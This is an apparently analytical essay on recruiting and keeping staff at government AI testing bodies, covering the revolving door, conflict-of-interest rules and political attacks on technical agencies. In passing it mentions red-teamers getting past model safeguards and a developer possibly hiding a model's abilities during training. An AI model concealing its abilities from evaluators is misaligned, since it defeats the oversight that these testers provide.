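For comparison, AISI alone had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The American total included people in supporting roles as well as AI specialists, and many of these recruits joined agencies that wanted help using AI in their own work. A data scientist who improves the processing of benefit claims doesn't help CAISI test a frontier model. Probably only a small fraction of the 200 could have done so.

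The drive used faster hiring procedures. The personnel agency had authorised "direct hire", which lets managers skip much of the usual ranking and selection, for technical AI jobs through 2028. The America First Policy Institute thinks this made it easier to choose between candidates, but that attracting suitable ones remained the greater challenge. Some of the new recruits then lost their jobs in the dismissals of 2025. By October 2026, Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) was calling for the government to rebuild its expertise.

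The Trump administration started its own programme, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. It plans to place cohorts of 1,000 fellows in technical jobs at federal agencies for one or two years, under managers from the private sector. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to spend $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary, which implies average pay of about $150,000.

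So a large number of technical people are at least curious about government work at that salary. But filling in a form doesn't commit anyone to taking a job, and the programme recruits for many kinds of technology work. If one in a thousand of those 35,000 people could design a good test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, that would be 35 people, more than CAISI's entire staff by the institute's count. If one in ten thousand could, it would be three or four. We can't tell from the total number of applicants which proportion is closer to the truth.

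### Hiring rules other than pay

Slow recruitment puts off the people who have the most other offers. The AI Office takes several months to hire someone, and Risto Uuk, who writes the newsletter on the AI Act, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. An engineer with an offer from Anthropic that expires in two weeks would have to reject it before knowing whether the Office wanted them, even if the Office raised its salary by 20%.

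The Office also has a limited pool of recruits because Commission staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most people working in London and San Francisco. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few Europeans have the right skills. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, and those who stay in Europe tend to prefer cities such as Paris, Amsterdam or London to Brussels. Being based in London helps AISI recruit, and its staff can also work from government offices in six other places, according to its advert.

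Pressure to balance nationalities further shrinks the pool. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this balance and suspects it reflects an unspoken political wish for a range of perspectives. If he is right, the problem would be easier to fix than the citizenship rule, because the Commission could decide to exempt a small technical unit, where eight specialists cannot represent 27 countries anyway.

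These problems seem to have hurt the Office most at senior level. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, so it can find technical staff. But in September 2025 it still had no head for its safety unit. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, concludes that the Office mostly had to settle for junior people because of bureaucracy and salary limits. It recommends hiring experts with recent industry experience at close to industry pay, and rates this as one of its harder proposals to carry out.

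Security clearances add a further delay after someone accepts the job. CFG puts the wait at 6 to 18 months for recruits from industry. A researcher who waited 18 months of a two-year appointment would have only six months left for classified work, and their inside knowledge of how companies build models would be going out of date. AISI reduces the problem by requiring only a basic check and a criminal record check before most technical staff start. It strongly prefers people who could pass the next level, but they can begin on unclassified tests in the meantime. A government could also start clearing likely recruits before it has a post for them, though some of that effort would be wasted.

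American officials often have to sell investments that conflict with their work, and the America First Policy Institute lists this among the things that put off AI experts. An engineer at a private AI company might hold $2 million of its shares and expect another $3 million for staying three more years. To join CAISI, they would probably have to sell the shares they hold, perhaps at a bad time, and give up the other $3 million. Compared with that, the difference between a salary of $195,000 and one of $250,000 hardly matters. The rule is still necessary, because an evaluator whose savings depended on OpenAI's share price could not credibly judge OpenAI's models.

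The institute proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve, whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This avoids most of the pay gap and might work well for the Pentagon, where the institute wants to try it first. But it suits frontier oversight badly, because an OpenAI employee could not fairly test OpenAI's models, and Anthropic would be unlikely to want one testing its own. Borrowing people from universities is safer. American agencies can already do this under a scheme that lets them share the cost with the home institution, and AISI did something similar with Gal.

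### Who comes for less money

Recruits such as Irving, Leung and Christiano show that some experts will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's advert suggests why, or at least what its recruiters think attracts them. It offers access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing power, influence on government decisions, talented colleagues, and freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. No AI company can offer the same access to unreleased models, since OpenAI's staff, for example, do not get to test Anthropic's.

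Adverts are weak evidence of what people want, and the staff list includes only those who accepted. Nobody has published how many people turned AISI down or what their other offers were. Many recruits may not have given up much pay. A university researcher on £55,000 who joins AISI at £105,000 has nearly doubled their salary, so hiring them is little evidence that the mission attracts staff.

METR is a non-profit with no shares to give, yet its staff accept salaries below what many could earn at a frontier company. This suggests that some experts will take less money for work they consider important. AISI has to compete for these experts with METR, which pays up to $340,000 and has no civil service rules, and with the companies themselves. The America First Policy Institute observes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission and start-up atmosphere, and someone who worries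 about dangerous AI may reasonably decide to work on safety at Anthropic, where frontier models are developed.

How well a government can recruit therefore depends heavily on the kind of expert it wants. Biologists and chemists should be among the easier experts to recruit. Their other employers are mostly universities, public laboratories and drug companies, so the pay gap is probably closer to the 29% the Congressional Budget Office found than to the gap for AI researchers. Security specialists have better-paid options, but governments have recruited them for intelligence work for decades, and some already hold clearances.

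Researchers early in their careers also have good reasons to join AISI. It promises them responsibility for important problems and lets them publish, which many companies restrict. A few years there would also make them more attractive to any employer. Academics of all ages have traditionally accepted lower pay for similar freedoms. But Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are drawing both professors and students away from universities. If that continues, governments will have fewer academics to recruit and will compete with those companies for more of their candidates.

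Public service appeals least to engineers who have recently trained frontier models, particularly those in the middle of their careers. They have the most shares to lose, they may have a mortgage in an expensive city, and early access to a model matters less to someone who helped build one. Public service probably also has little appeal for the engineers who keep large computing systems running. They are less likely to care about publishing, and every technology company needs them, so they can find well-paid jobs outside both AISI and the frontier developers.

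A government can manage without many people from those two groups. Most evaluations need someone who can attack a finished model, which doesn't require knowing how to train one. A few questions do require that knowledge, such as whether a company could have hidden an ability during training, or whether its explanation of a failed safeguard is plausible. A government might answer these by hiring one or two people who have already made their money at a company, or by paying former employees as consultants once their shares no longer create a conflict of interest.

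AISI's best recruiting argument, the chance to work on unreleased models, also depends on access that it cannot guarantee. If interruptions like those of 2026 happened regularly, researchers would have much less reason to take a large pay cut to join.

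## How long experts stay and what moving to industry does

Even a government that recruits well has to keep replacing the people who leave. If staff leave at a constant rate and stay for T years on average, a body with N posts has to hire N/T people a year. The share of its staff with more than three years' service is e^(−3/T), where e is about 2.718. AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, and for a body of that size the model gives these results:

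| Average stay | Hires a year | Staff with over three years' service | Staff in their first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 45 | 20 (22%) | 20 |
| 3 years | 30 | 33 (37%) | 14 |
| 5 years | 18 | 49 (55%) | 9 |
| 10 years | 9 | 67 (74%) | 4 |

If experts stayed two years on average, the body would need 45 new ones a year to stay the same size, and it would have one experienced person to train each newcomer. If they stayed five years on average, it would have more than five experienced people per newcomer. Another assumption in the model is that a replacement starts the day someone leaves. If each post stayed empty for four months, the body would have about 13 vacancies at any time with a two-year average stay, and fewer than six with a five-year one.

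Data on American bank regulators give some idea of how long regulatory staff normally stay. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for a bank regulator. About 88% of those who started in 1988 spent at least three years in regulation, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. In the model, this means average stays of about 23 years and 7 years. Some of the fall may not be real, because people who started in 1988 may have left short early jobs off CVs they wrote much later. But even the later group stayed far longer than two years on average, though the most educated staff tended to leave soonest.

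AISI, CAISI and the AI Office don't appear to publish turnover rates, and headcounts don't show how many people have left. AISI's technical staff grew from about 90 in August 2025 to over 100 in July 2026. It could have grown that much by hiring ten people and losing nobody, or by hiring 55 and losing 45. The second would be much more worrying for anyone relying on AISI's judgement.

Lucca and colleagues also found that more regulators left for the private sector when the economy was strong. The public AI bodies have existed only during an AI boom, so keeping staff might become easier if the industry's hiring slowed.

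### What makes officials learn the job

Long service is only useful if people spend it becoming better at the work. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, use a mathematical model to study when officials will do this. In the model, a legislature first decides how much freedom to give an official. The official then chooses whether to make the effort to become an expert, and later whether to stay in government. Even an official who wants to stay may lose the job.

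In the model, the result of a policy is x + ω, where x is the official's decision and ω stands for circumstances that only an expert can see in advance. The legislature limits x to the range from −D to D. If ω is 3, a non-expert who wants a result of 0 would choose x = 0 and get 3. An expert with the same goal would choose x = −3 and get 0, but only if D is at least 3. If D is 1, the closest an expert can get is 2, so the expertise is worth much less.

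Some officials in the model care about policy (the "zealots") and others care only about material rewards (the "slackers"). Slackers never become experts, because they gain nothing from better policy. Zealots do, but only if they both expect to keep the job long enough to use what they learn and have enough freedom to act on it.

The argument applies only to knowledge that loses value when someone leaves government. Gailmard and Patty note that the job market already rewards portable skills. AI testers have many such skills. A red-teamer on a two-year contract has good reason to learn new ways of getting past a model's safeguards, since Anthropic or OpenAI would pay well for that skill. The same person has much less reason to learn what evidence the AI Office needs to justify an order under Article 93, or to compare five years of a company's system cards to see which promises it kept. Short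 contracts could therefore produce testers who are excellent at getting past safeguards but know little about how to use their findings in regulation.

Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) reach a compatible conclusion in a related model. They find that an agency whose staff acquire skills that companies want needs quite different pay and promotion rules from one whose staff don't. For an AI body, this probably means rewarding the less marketable work directly, for instance by promoting people who become good at building enforcement cases.

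Relying on zealots has a political drawback. In Gailmard and Patty's model, only officials with policy views of their own become experts, and those views may differ from the legislature's. The people most willing to spend ten years testing AI for a civil service salary are probably more worried about it than the average minister. A minister might respond by limiting what these staff can test or publish. If the model is right, those limits would also give them less reason to become experts.

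### Permanent posts and fixed terms

A term appointment is a government job with a fixed end date, often two to four years away. The US Digital Service, based in the White House, and 18F, a similar team in the General Services Administration, used limited terms to hire technologists, usually for a maximum of four years. An engineer who would never choose a career in the civil service might agree to two years of it, and the government keeps getting people who have recently worked in industry.

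Fixed terms leave the body with fewer experienced staff than the average length of stay suggests. If all 90 staff served exactly two years, the body would still hire 45 people a year, but nobody would have three years' service. If everyone served exactly four years, a quarter of the staff would have at least three years' service. If people instead left at a constant rate after four years on average, the share would be 47%, because some would stay for eight or ten years, which a fixed term prevents.

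Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, and governments find it hard to dismiss permanent staff who fall behind. This is less of a problem with staff who test every new model, because they keep learning, than with managers or people hired because they know how a particular company trains its models.

A government body could mix permanent and short-term staff. If AISI had 30 permanent specialists who stayed eight years on average, and 60 others who left at a constant rate after an average of two, it would need to hire about 34 people a year. About 34 of the 90 would have over three years' service, compared with 20 if everyone stayed two years on average. The permanent staff could handle enforcement evidence, classified work and the records of past tests, while more of the short-term staff worked on new attacks.

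The US Tech Force takes short service furthest, with fellows serving for one or two years. Some of them may come from partner companies and could reasonably expect to go back. This matters little if a fellow is repairing a benefits website, but a fellow at CAISI could end up judging a model made by a company they used to work for and expect to rejoin.

Short terms also leave more of the staff looking for their next job. With fixed two-year terms, half of the staff are in their final year at any time. If staff instead leave at a constant rate and stay five years on average, 18% are in their final year. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites evidence that commissioners who later went to industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office. A body that relies on two-year terms therefore has good reason to check whether its own testers who leave for industry show the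 same shift.

### Whether future jobs buy leniency or reward rigour

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. On one account, officials who want a job at a company go easy on it, which contributes to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. On the other account, companies want to hire skilled people, so ambitious officials show their skill by being rigorous.

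Officials who are strict to advance their careers can also cause problems. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) describes a theory that officials extend regulation to create demand for their own services when they leave. An AI evaluator who planned to start an auditing firm, for example, would benefit from a rule requiring more audits, whether or not the audits found anything.

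The best-known evidence for rigour comes from the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 (31%) had joined private law firms, and 37 had left for other kinds of employer. The study compared the lawyers by the damages they won, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

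SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher enforcers while at the agency. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC work had ended in 28% higher damages. They were also about 7% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and about 7% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The researchers controlled for law school and experience, and found the pattern only among lawyers who joined specialist firms, which counts against the explanation that better lawyers simply win more and get better offers.

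DeHaan and colleagues also found some signs of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, or when they joined firms with many former SEC staff. A bigger limitation is that the study could not cover cases the SEC chose not to bring, so it would have missed a lawyer who dropped a case against a future employer but was very tough in the cases that remained. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court.

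Lucca and colleagues' study of bank regulators' CVs is consistent with the main SEC result. It compared moves into the private sector with severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. But banks under pressure need people who understand their regulator, and they could hire lenient regulators as easily as strict ones. The study measures flows of workers, so it can't show how any individual regulator treated a future employer.

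Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so an examiner can't easily pick out a favoured firm's strong applications. Examiners who later left for a firm had granted it 12.6% to 17.6% more patents. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district, where they might have hoped to work.

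The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality. Together, these results are hard to explain without some favouritism, though it need not have involved an explicit deal.

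There is much less evidence on medicines. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010. They started from the FDA's reviews of approved drugs, then looked up the reviewers' later jobs, according to Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* Of the reviewers, 26 left the FDA, and 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies.

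That shows how common such moves were, but Bien and Prasad did not test whether those 15 had been more lenient. They also couldn't include reviewers of rejected drugs, because the FDA keeps the documents on those drugs secret. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the agency, replied that its reviews have so many checks that one person would struggle to do something inappropriate without someone noticing.

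### Why the results differ

These findings can be reconciled because the SEC study measures how tough a lawyer was in general, while the patent study measures whether an examiner was softer on one firm than on others. An examiner who was strict with 20 firms and generous to the one they hoped to join would still look tough on average.

SEC lawyers and patent examiners also have different incentives. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how a strong case works, and an SEC lawyer can show this in open court. A patent firm wants its clients' applications granted, so every lenient decision by an examiner helps it directly. Few people would notice one generous decision among an examiner's hundreds, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval of these decisions as mostly a "rubber stamp".

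The prospect of a job in industry probably gives government testers a good incentive to look hard for flaws in AI models. When a member of AISI's red team finds a new way past a model's safeguards, the company can fix it, and the tester has demonstrated a skill the company wants to hire. The incentive is weaker for choices nobody sees, such as stopping an attack after two days instead of five, or describing a result as moderate when it might be serious. A decision to delay a release would be visible, but it would cost the company money without showing much technical skill.

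AI evaluators also have few possible employers. An evaluator who annoys OpenAI loses one of perhaps five to eight companies that pay frontier salaries, while a patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to hundreds of others. But AI companies' safety teams may want people with a record of finding problems. On balance, the revolving door probably makes government evaluators better at finding flaws but less willing to draw conclusions that would cost the companies money.

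A government can guard against favouritism without stopping staff from leaving for industry. It could have two testers sign off on each finding, assign staff to companies at random, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Sharfstein's defence of the FDA depends on checks like these. Such checks would also have made favouritism harder at the patent office, where a single junior examiner had wide discretion.

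### Moves between the AI bodies and the companies

The publicly recorded job moves in AI are mostly those of senior people and a few specialists. Several joined government from companies, including Irving and Leung at AISI and, according to Transformer, Simon Möller, who left Google for the AI Office's safety unit. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining.

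Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, made the clearest move in the other direction. She oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). Concordia's staff profile *Elizabeth Kelly* now lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments.

Nothing in this suggests that Kelly favoured Anthropic, and the institute made a similar agreement with the company's main rival. Her earlier government work was in economic policy, so Anthropic was not simply hiring a model tester. But her move shows why rules aimed only at technical staff would miss part of the problem, because the person who negotiates access has at least as much opportunity to favour a company as the person who runs the tests.

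In Britain, Matt Clifford, the architect of the government's AI strategy, took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing Aria, a public research funding agency. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford then agreed to leave Aria. He did not work for AISI, but the case suggests that British rules on outside jobs left much to individual judgement.

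Some experts leave full-time government work without joining a company. Leung stepped back from her full-time post as AISI's chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. AISI lost a full-time technical leader but can still ask for her advice. This is a sensible arrangement for anyone who would otherwise leave altogether.

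These cases are too few to show whether public AI bodies favour future employers, and they are very weak evidence about ordinary testers, whose moves rarely make the news. A fair test, like the patent study, would compare how the same evaluator treated different companies and then check which one hired that evaluator. With 90 testers and a handful of companies, collecting enough cases might take many years.

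Departures to industry also have benefits. A body that lost 45 experts a year would have 225 former staff after five years, many of them probably at AI companies. They could explain to colleagues what a serious test looks like, and might push for better tests. But they would also know what the government looks for and what it tends to miss, and an unscrupulous company could use that knowledge to get a dangerous model through government testing.

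### Rules on conflicts of interest

The most familiar remedy is a cooling-off period, which restricts what officials can do for some time after they leave. Its effect depends heavily on what it restricts. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not appear before the agency for his new law firm's clients for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he might still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A similar rule for AI evaluators would deter few recruits and achieve little, because companies would usually hire them to work on models, not to argue with regulators.

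A ban on working for AI companies at all would be more effective, but much more expensive. An expert who gives up $750,000 a year to work for the government for two years loses $1.5 million. A one-year ban afterwards would increase that loss by half, to $2.25 million, even if the government kept paying the expert's salary during the ban. If that salary were $200,000 and all 45 people leaving each year took the paid break, the government would spend $9 million a year, nearly as much as CAISI's whole budget.

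Several researchers warn that such rules would hurt recruitment. Tabakovic and Wollmann give this warning even though they found favouritism, and they add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a similar warning from a study of bank regulators. The warnings are plausible, but neither study measured how many recruits a ban would deter.

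A narrower ban could cover only companies whose models the official had tested in the past year. At a body like AISI, that might still include every major developer. The body could assign each tester to one or two companies, but testers would then be less likely to notice when two companies describe the same weakness differently.

Eckstein and colleagues argue that restrictions on moving to industry should vary by agency and by the job someone moves to. Of the 6,430 directors and senior executives they examined at the largest American public companies, 495 had worked in the public sector, and only 128 of those had joined a company in the sector they used to work on. The average gap between leaving government and taking the current job was 3.7 years for people from the Federal Reserve and 11.4 years for people from the SEC. Some will have had other private jobs in between, and the study leaves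 out law firms and ordinary technical staff, so it doesn't show how long an AI tester's ban should be. But it suggests that a single rule for the whole government would fit some agencies badly.

For AI, the strictest rules should probably apply to the few people who negotiate access, decide on enforcement or choose which findings reach ministers. A six-month or one-year ban on joining a company they had dealt with would affect perhaps a dozen people. The rules for ordinary testers could instead require them to disclose any job talks with a company and immediately stop working on its models.

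Stepping aside from a decision in this way is called recusal. It has little effect on the official, but the agency loses their expertise when it may need it most. When the SEC settled a case with JPMorgan Chase, two of its five commissioners recused themselves because of past legal work for the bank, and the other three approved the settlement two to one, according to POGO's *SEC Recusals Highlight Revolving Door Dangers*. The agency's co-director of enforcement also stepped aside.

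A small AI body with eight leading experts, two for each of four kinds of risk, could have the same problem. If two of the eight had come from OpenAI, and their backgrounds were unrelated to their specialities, there would be about a 14% chance that both covered the same risk, leaving nobody senior to review OpenAI's models for it. With three former OpenAI staff, the chance that two of them covered the same risk would rise to 43%. The easiest solution is to hire from several companies and universities, or to borrow an expert from another country's institute when necessary.

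Making recruits sell their shares removes an obvious reason to favour a former employer, but it puts off engineers with large stock awards. It doesn't remove the incentive to favour a future employer, since an evaluator who has sold all their OpenAI shares can still hope to earn more by going back. Governments can soften the rule by letting recruits delay tax on the sale or move the money into a broad investment fund, but neither replaces the unvested shares they lose by leaving their old job.

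Secondments, in which someone works temporarily for another organisation and then returns, avoid most of the recruitment problem because the person doesn't have to give up a career and the employer may keep paying part of the salary. Von Knebel gives examples from Britain, Singapore and Canada, where a federal exchange programme aims to bring 50 outside leaders into the public service. But a secondee from an AI company has a stronger conflict of interest than someone who hopes to work there, because the secondee already has a job to return to.

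A secondee from Google could still help a government build testing software or set up its computers, as long as someone else tested Google's models and kept the results from the secondee. Secondees from universities, METR or another country's institute could do more of the testing. Von Knebel warns that temporary expertise can make a regulator more dependent on outsiders if the regulator doesn't build its own, so secondees should spend part of their time training permanent staff and writing down how the tests work.

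Governments could learn which of these rules they need by tracking where their staff go, as Eckstein and colleagues recommend. AISI could publish how many technical staff left each year, how long they had worked there, and how many joined a company whose models they had tested. It could do this without naming anyone, and the figures would cost almost nothing to collect.

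## Whether technical bodies survive hostile politics

A testing body can recruit well, keep its staff for years and still lose most of them in a week if politicians turn against it. The risk of closure also shortens the time experts can expect to stay, which gives them less reason to learn the parts of the job that no company would pay for. If experts stay five years on average, and each year brings a further 10% risk that a new government closes the body, the average stay falls to about three years and four months. A body of 90 people that loses 18 in a year still has 72 who can train the replacements, but closure removes everybody at once and leaves nobody to explain how the tests worked.

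American politicians have attacked or closed several technical bodies, and one of the best-known cases involved the agency that now houses CAISI.

### A battery additive and the National Bureau of Standards

NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, was founded by statute in 1901 and had more than 4,500 staff in 1953. Congress gave it roughly $8 million a year directly, and other agencies, mainly the armed forces, paid it several times as much for work such as weapons research.

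The trouble came from one of the Bureau's smaller jobs, testing battery additives. It had done this for decades and found the additives useless. Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out batteries. The Bureau compared batteries containing AD-X2 with untreated ones and found no benefit, and the Post Office relied on its work when it issued a mail fraud order against Ritchie's company. But many of Ritchie's satisfied customers wrote to Congress, and a Senate committee published tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which it interpreted as supporting him.

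Sinclair Weeks, commerce secretary in the new Eisenhower administration, thought the government was treating a small business unfairly. In March 1953 he forced the Bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks told senators that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". He meant that AD-X2 presumably had some effect, since people kept buying it.

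Scientists protested, and several hundred of the Bureau's staff reportedly threatened to leave. In April Weeks let Astin stay temporarily while the National Academy of Sciences arranged a review of the tests. He reinstated Astin permanently in August, and that autumn the Academy's committee found that the Bureau's work was sound and that AD-X2 had no merit. Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

The dispute ended well for Astin and the test results, and people usually call it a victory for science, but the Bureau came out of it smaller. A separate committee reviewed its functions and recommended moving the weapons work to the Defense Department, and about 2,000 staff went with it. Weapons work had crowded out research on measurement, so the recommendation was reasonable and not simply a punishment. Weeks also took over the nontechnical side of testing commercial products. The government kept its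 experts but made little use of their findings on AD-X2. The Post Office withdrew its order and the Federal Trade Commission later dismissed its own case against Ritchie, so he went on selling the product.

Any competent laboratory could check Astin's results by buying some AD-X2 and a few batteries. The head of an AI testing body might not have that advantage. If a minister dismissed the director of AISI over a finding that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, reviewers would need security clearance and the developer's cooperation to repeat the test. The developer might have changed the model by then.

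### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the president's experts for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. In its last years, OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The staff consulted many outside experts and produced some 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

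Some of those studies made enemies for OTA. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a paper for OTA that the space-based missile shield President Reagan wanted had very little chance of protecting the country. Defence officials attacked the paper, and supporters of the shield remembered it. Other critics complained that a full study could take two years, so Congress might vote before it arrived.

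The 1994 election probably mattered more than either complaint. Republicans won both chambers after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to show they would start with Congress. Few voters had heard of OTA. Its main users were the committee chairs who had requested its studies, and the election had just replaced them.

OTA had Republican defenders, including Representative Amo Houghton of New York, and in 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version inside the Library of Congress. The Senate would not agree, and the final budget gave OTA only enough money to close, which it did that September. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it still exists legally but has no staff or budget. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to restart it, but the money was dropped in budget negotiations.

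The Government Accountability Office did set up a science and technology team that year, 24 years after OTA closed, and the team has since taken on much of OTA's work. Restoring a disbanded team of government AI testers might also take much longer than one election cycle, and AI would change far more in that time than most of OTA's subjects did.

### 18F and the US Digital Service

The Obama administration created both technology teams in 2014, after the disastrous launch of the federal website for buying health insurance. Neither had a statute of its own. The US Digital Service worked from the White House and sent small groups of engineers to repair important systems in other departments. It had around 200 staff in its later years. In 2021 Congress gave it $200 million through a pandemic relief law, far more than it had ever received.

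18F was part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. It was supposed to cover its costs by charging other agencies for its engineers' time, but GSA's inspector general found in 2016 that it had lost about $32 million in a little over two years. It had roughly 90 staff when it closed.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk. The office had long worked inside other agencies' computer systems and already had money and flexible hiring powers, so the new administration did not have to ask Congress for them. In February the administration dismissed about 40 of the existing staff. Another 21 resigned together later that month, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems.

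On 1 March, the General Services Administration told 18F's staff overnight that their work was not critical and that it was closing the team. Musk had posted in early February that he had "deleted" the group. He was replying to a post that attacked 18F as left-wing and tied it to Direct File, a free online tax-filing service it had helped build. Tax software companies and many Republicans disliked Direct File.

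The Digital Service shows the risk of placing a technical body as close as possible to the head of government. Its place in the White House gave it authority over much larger departments and helped it attract money, but also allowed the next president to turn it into something else in a day.

### CAISI under the second Trump administration

CAISI is in a similar legal position. The Biden administration created it by executive action in November 2023, and Congress has funded it without passing a law that defines its purpose.

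In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained at the time about "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). But CAISI kept evaluating models, and the change may have helped it, because the administration could support a body that was no longer called a safety institute. Britain had made a milder change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

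In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". A Commerce official told Mitchell instead that the department had changed its mind while Burns was still joining.

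If the Post's sources are right, Burns lost the job because of the kind of experience that made him useful in it. That makes it harder to recruit for other posts too. A researcher at a frontier company already has to give up shares and most of their salary to work for CAISI, and must now also consider whether a quarrel between their former employer and the president could end the job within a week.

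Chris Fall took over the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists earlier posts in naval research and at the research organisation MITRE. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But in April the department's spokesman had told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the published remarks did not mention a temporary post. In a letter to the department, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the White House had ousted both men, citing press reports that it had (Khanna, 2026). The public evidence doesn't settle why Fall left.

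Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, added CAISI to his duties. The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent director and that other staff had left too.

In June, officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the administration carried out the president's new executive order on AI testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the pause had lasted about five months. A short pause would have been defensible, since the order introduced classified benchmarks and someone had to decide what could safely become public. The testing framework also remains confidential. The administration declined to release key documents about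 it even after settling a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Politicians from both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish where possible and argued that its research helps American developers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna's letter followed in August. He was particularly concerned that CAISI would not publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, and he asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

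### Moving closer to the White House

Budd wrote to people involved in managing CAISI. Around April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The Associated Press story published a month later, about officials reporting informally to a White House office, probably describes the same arrangement.

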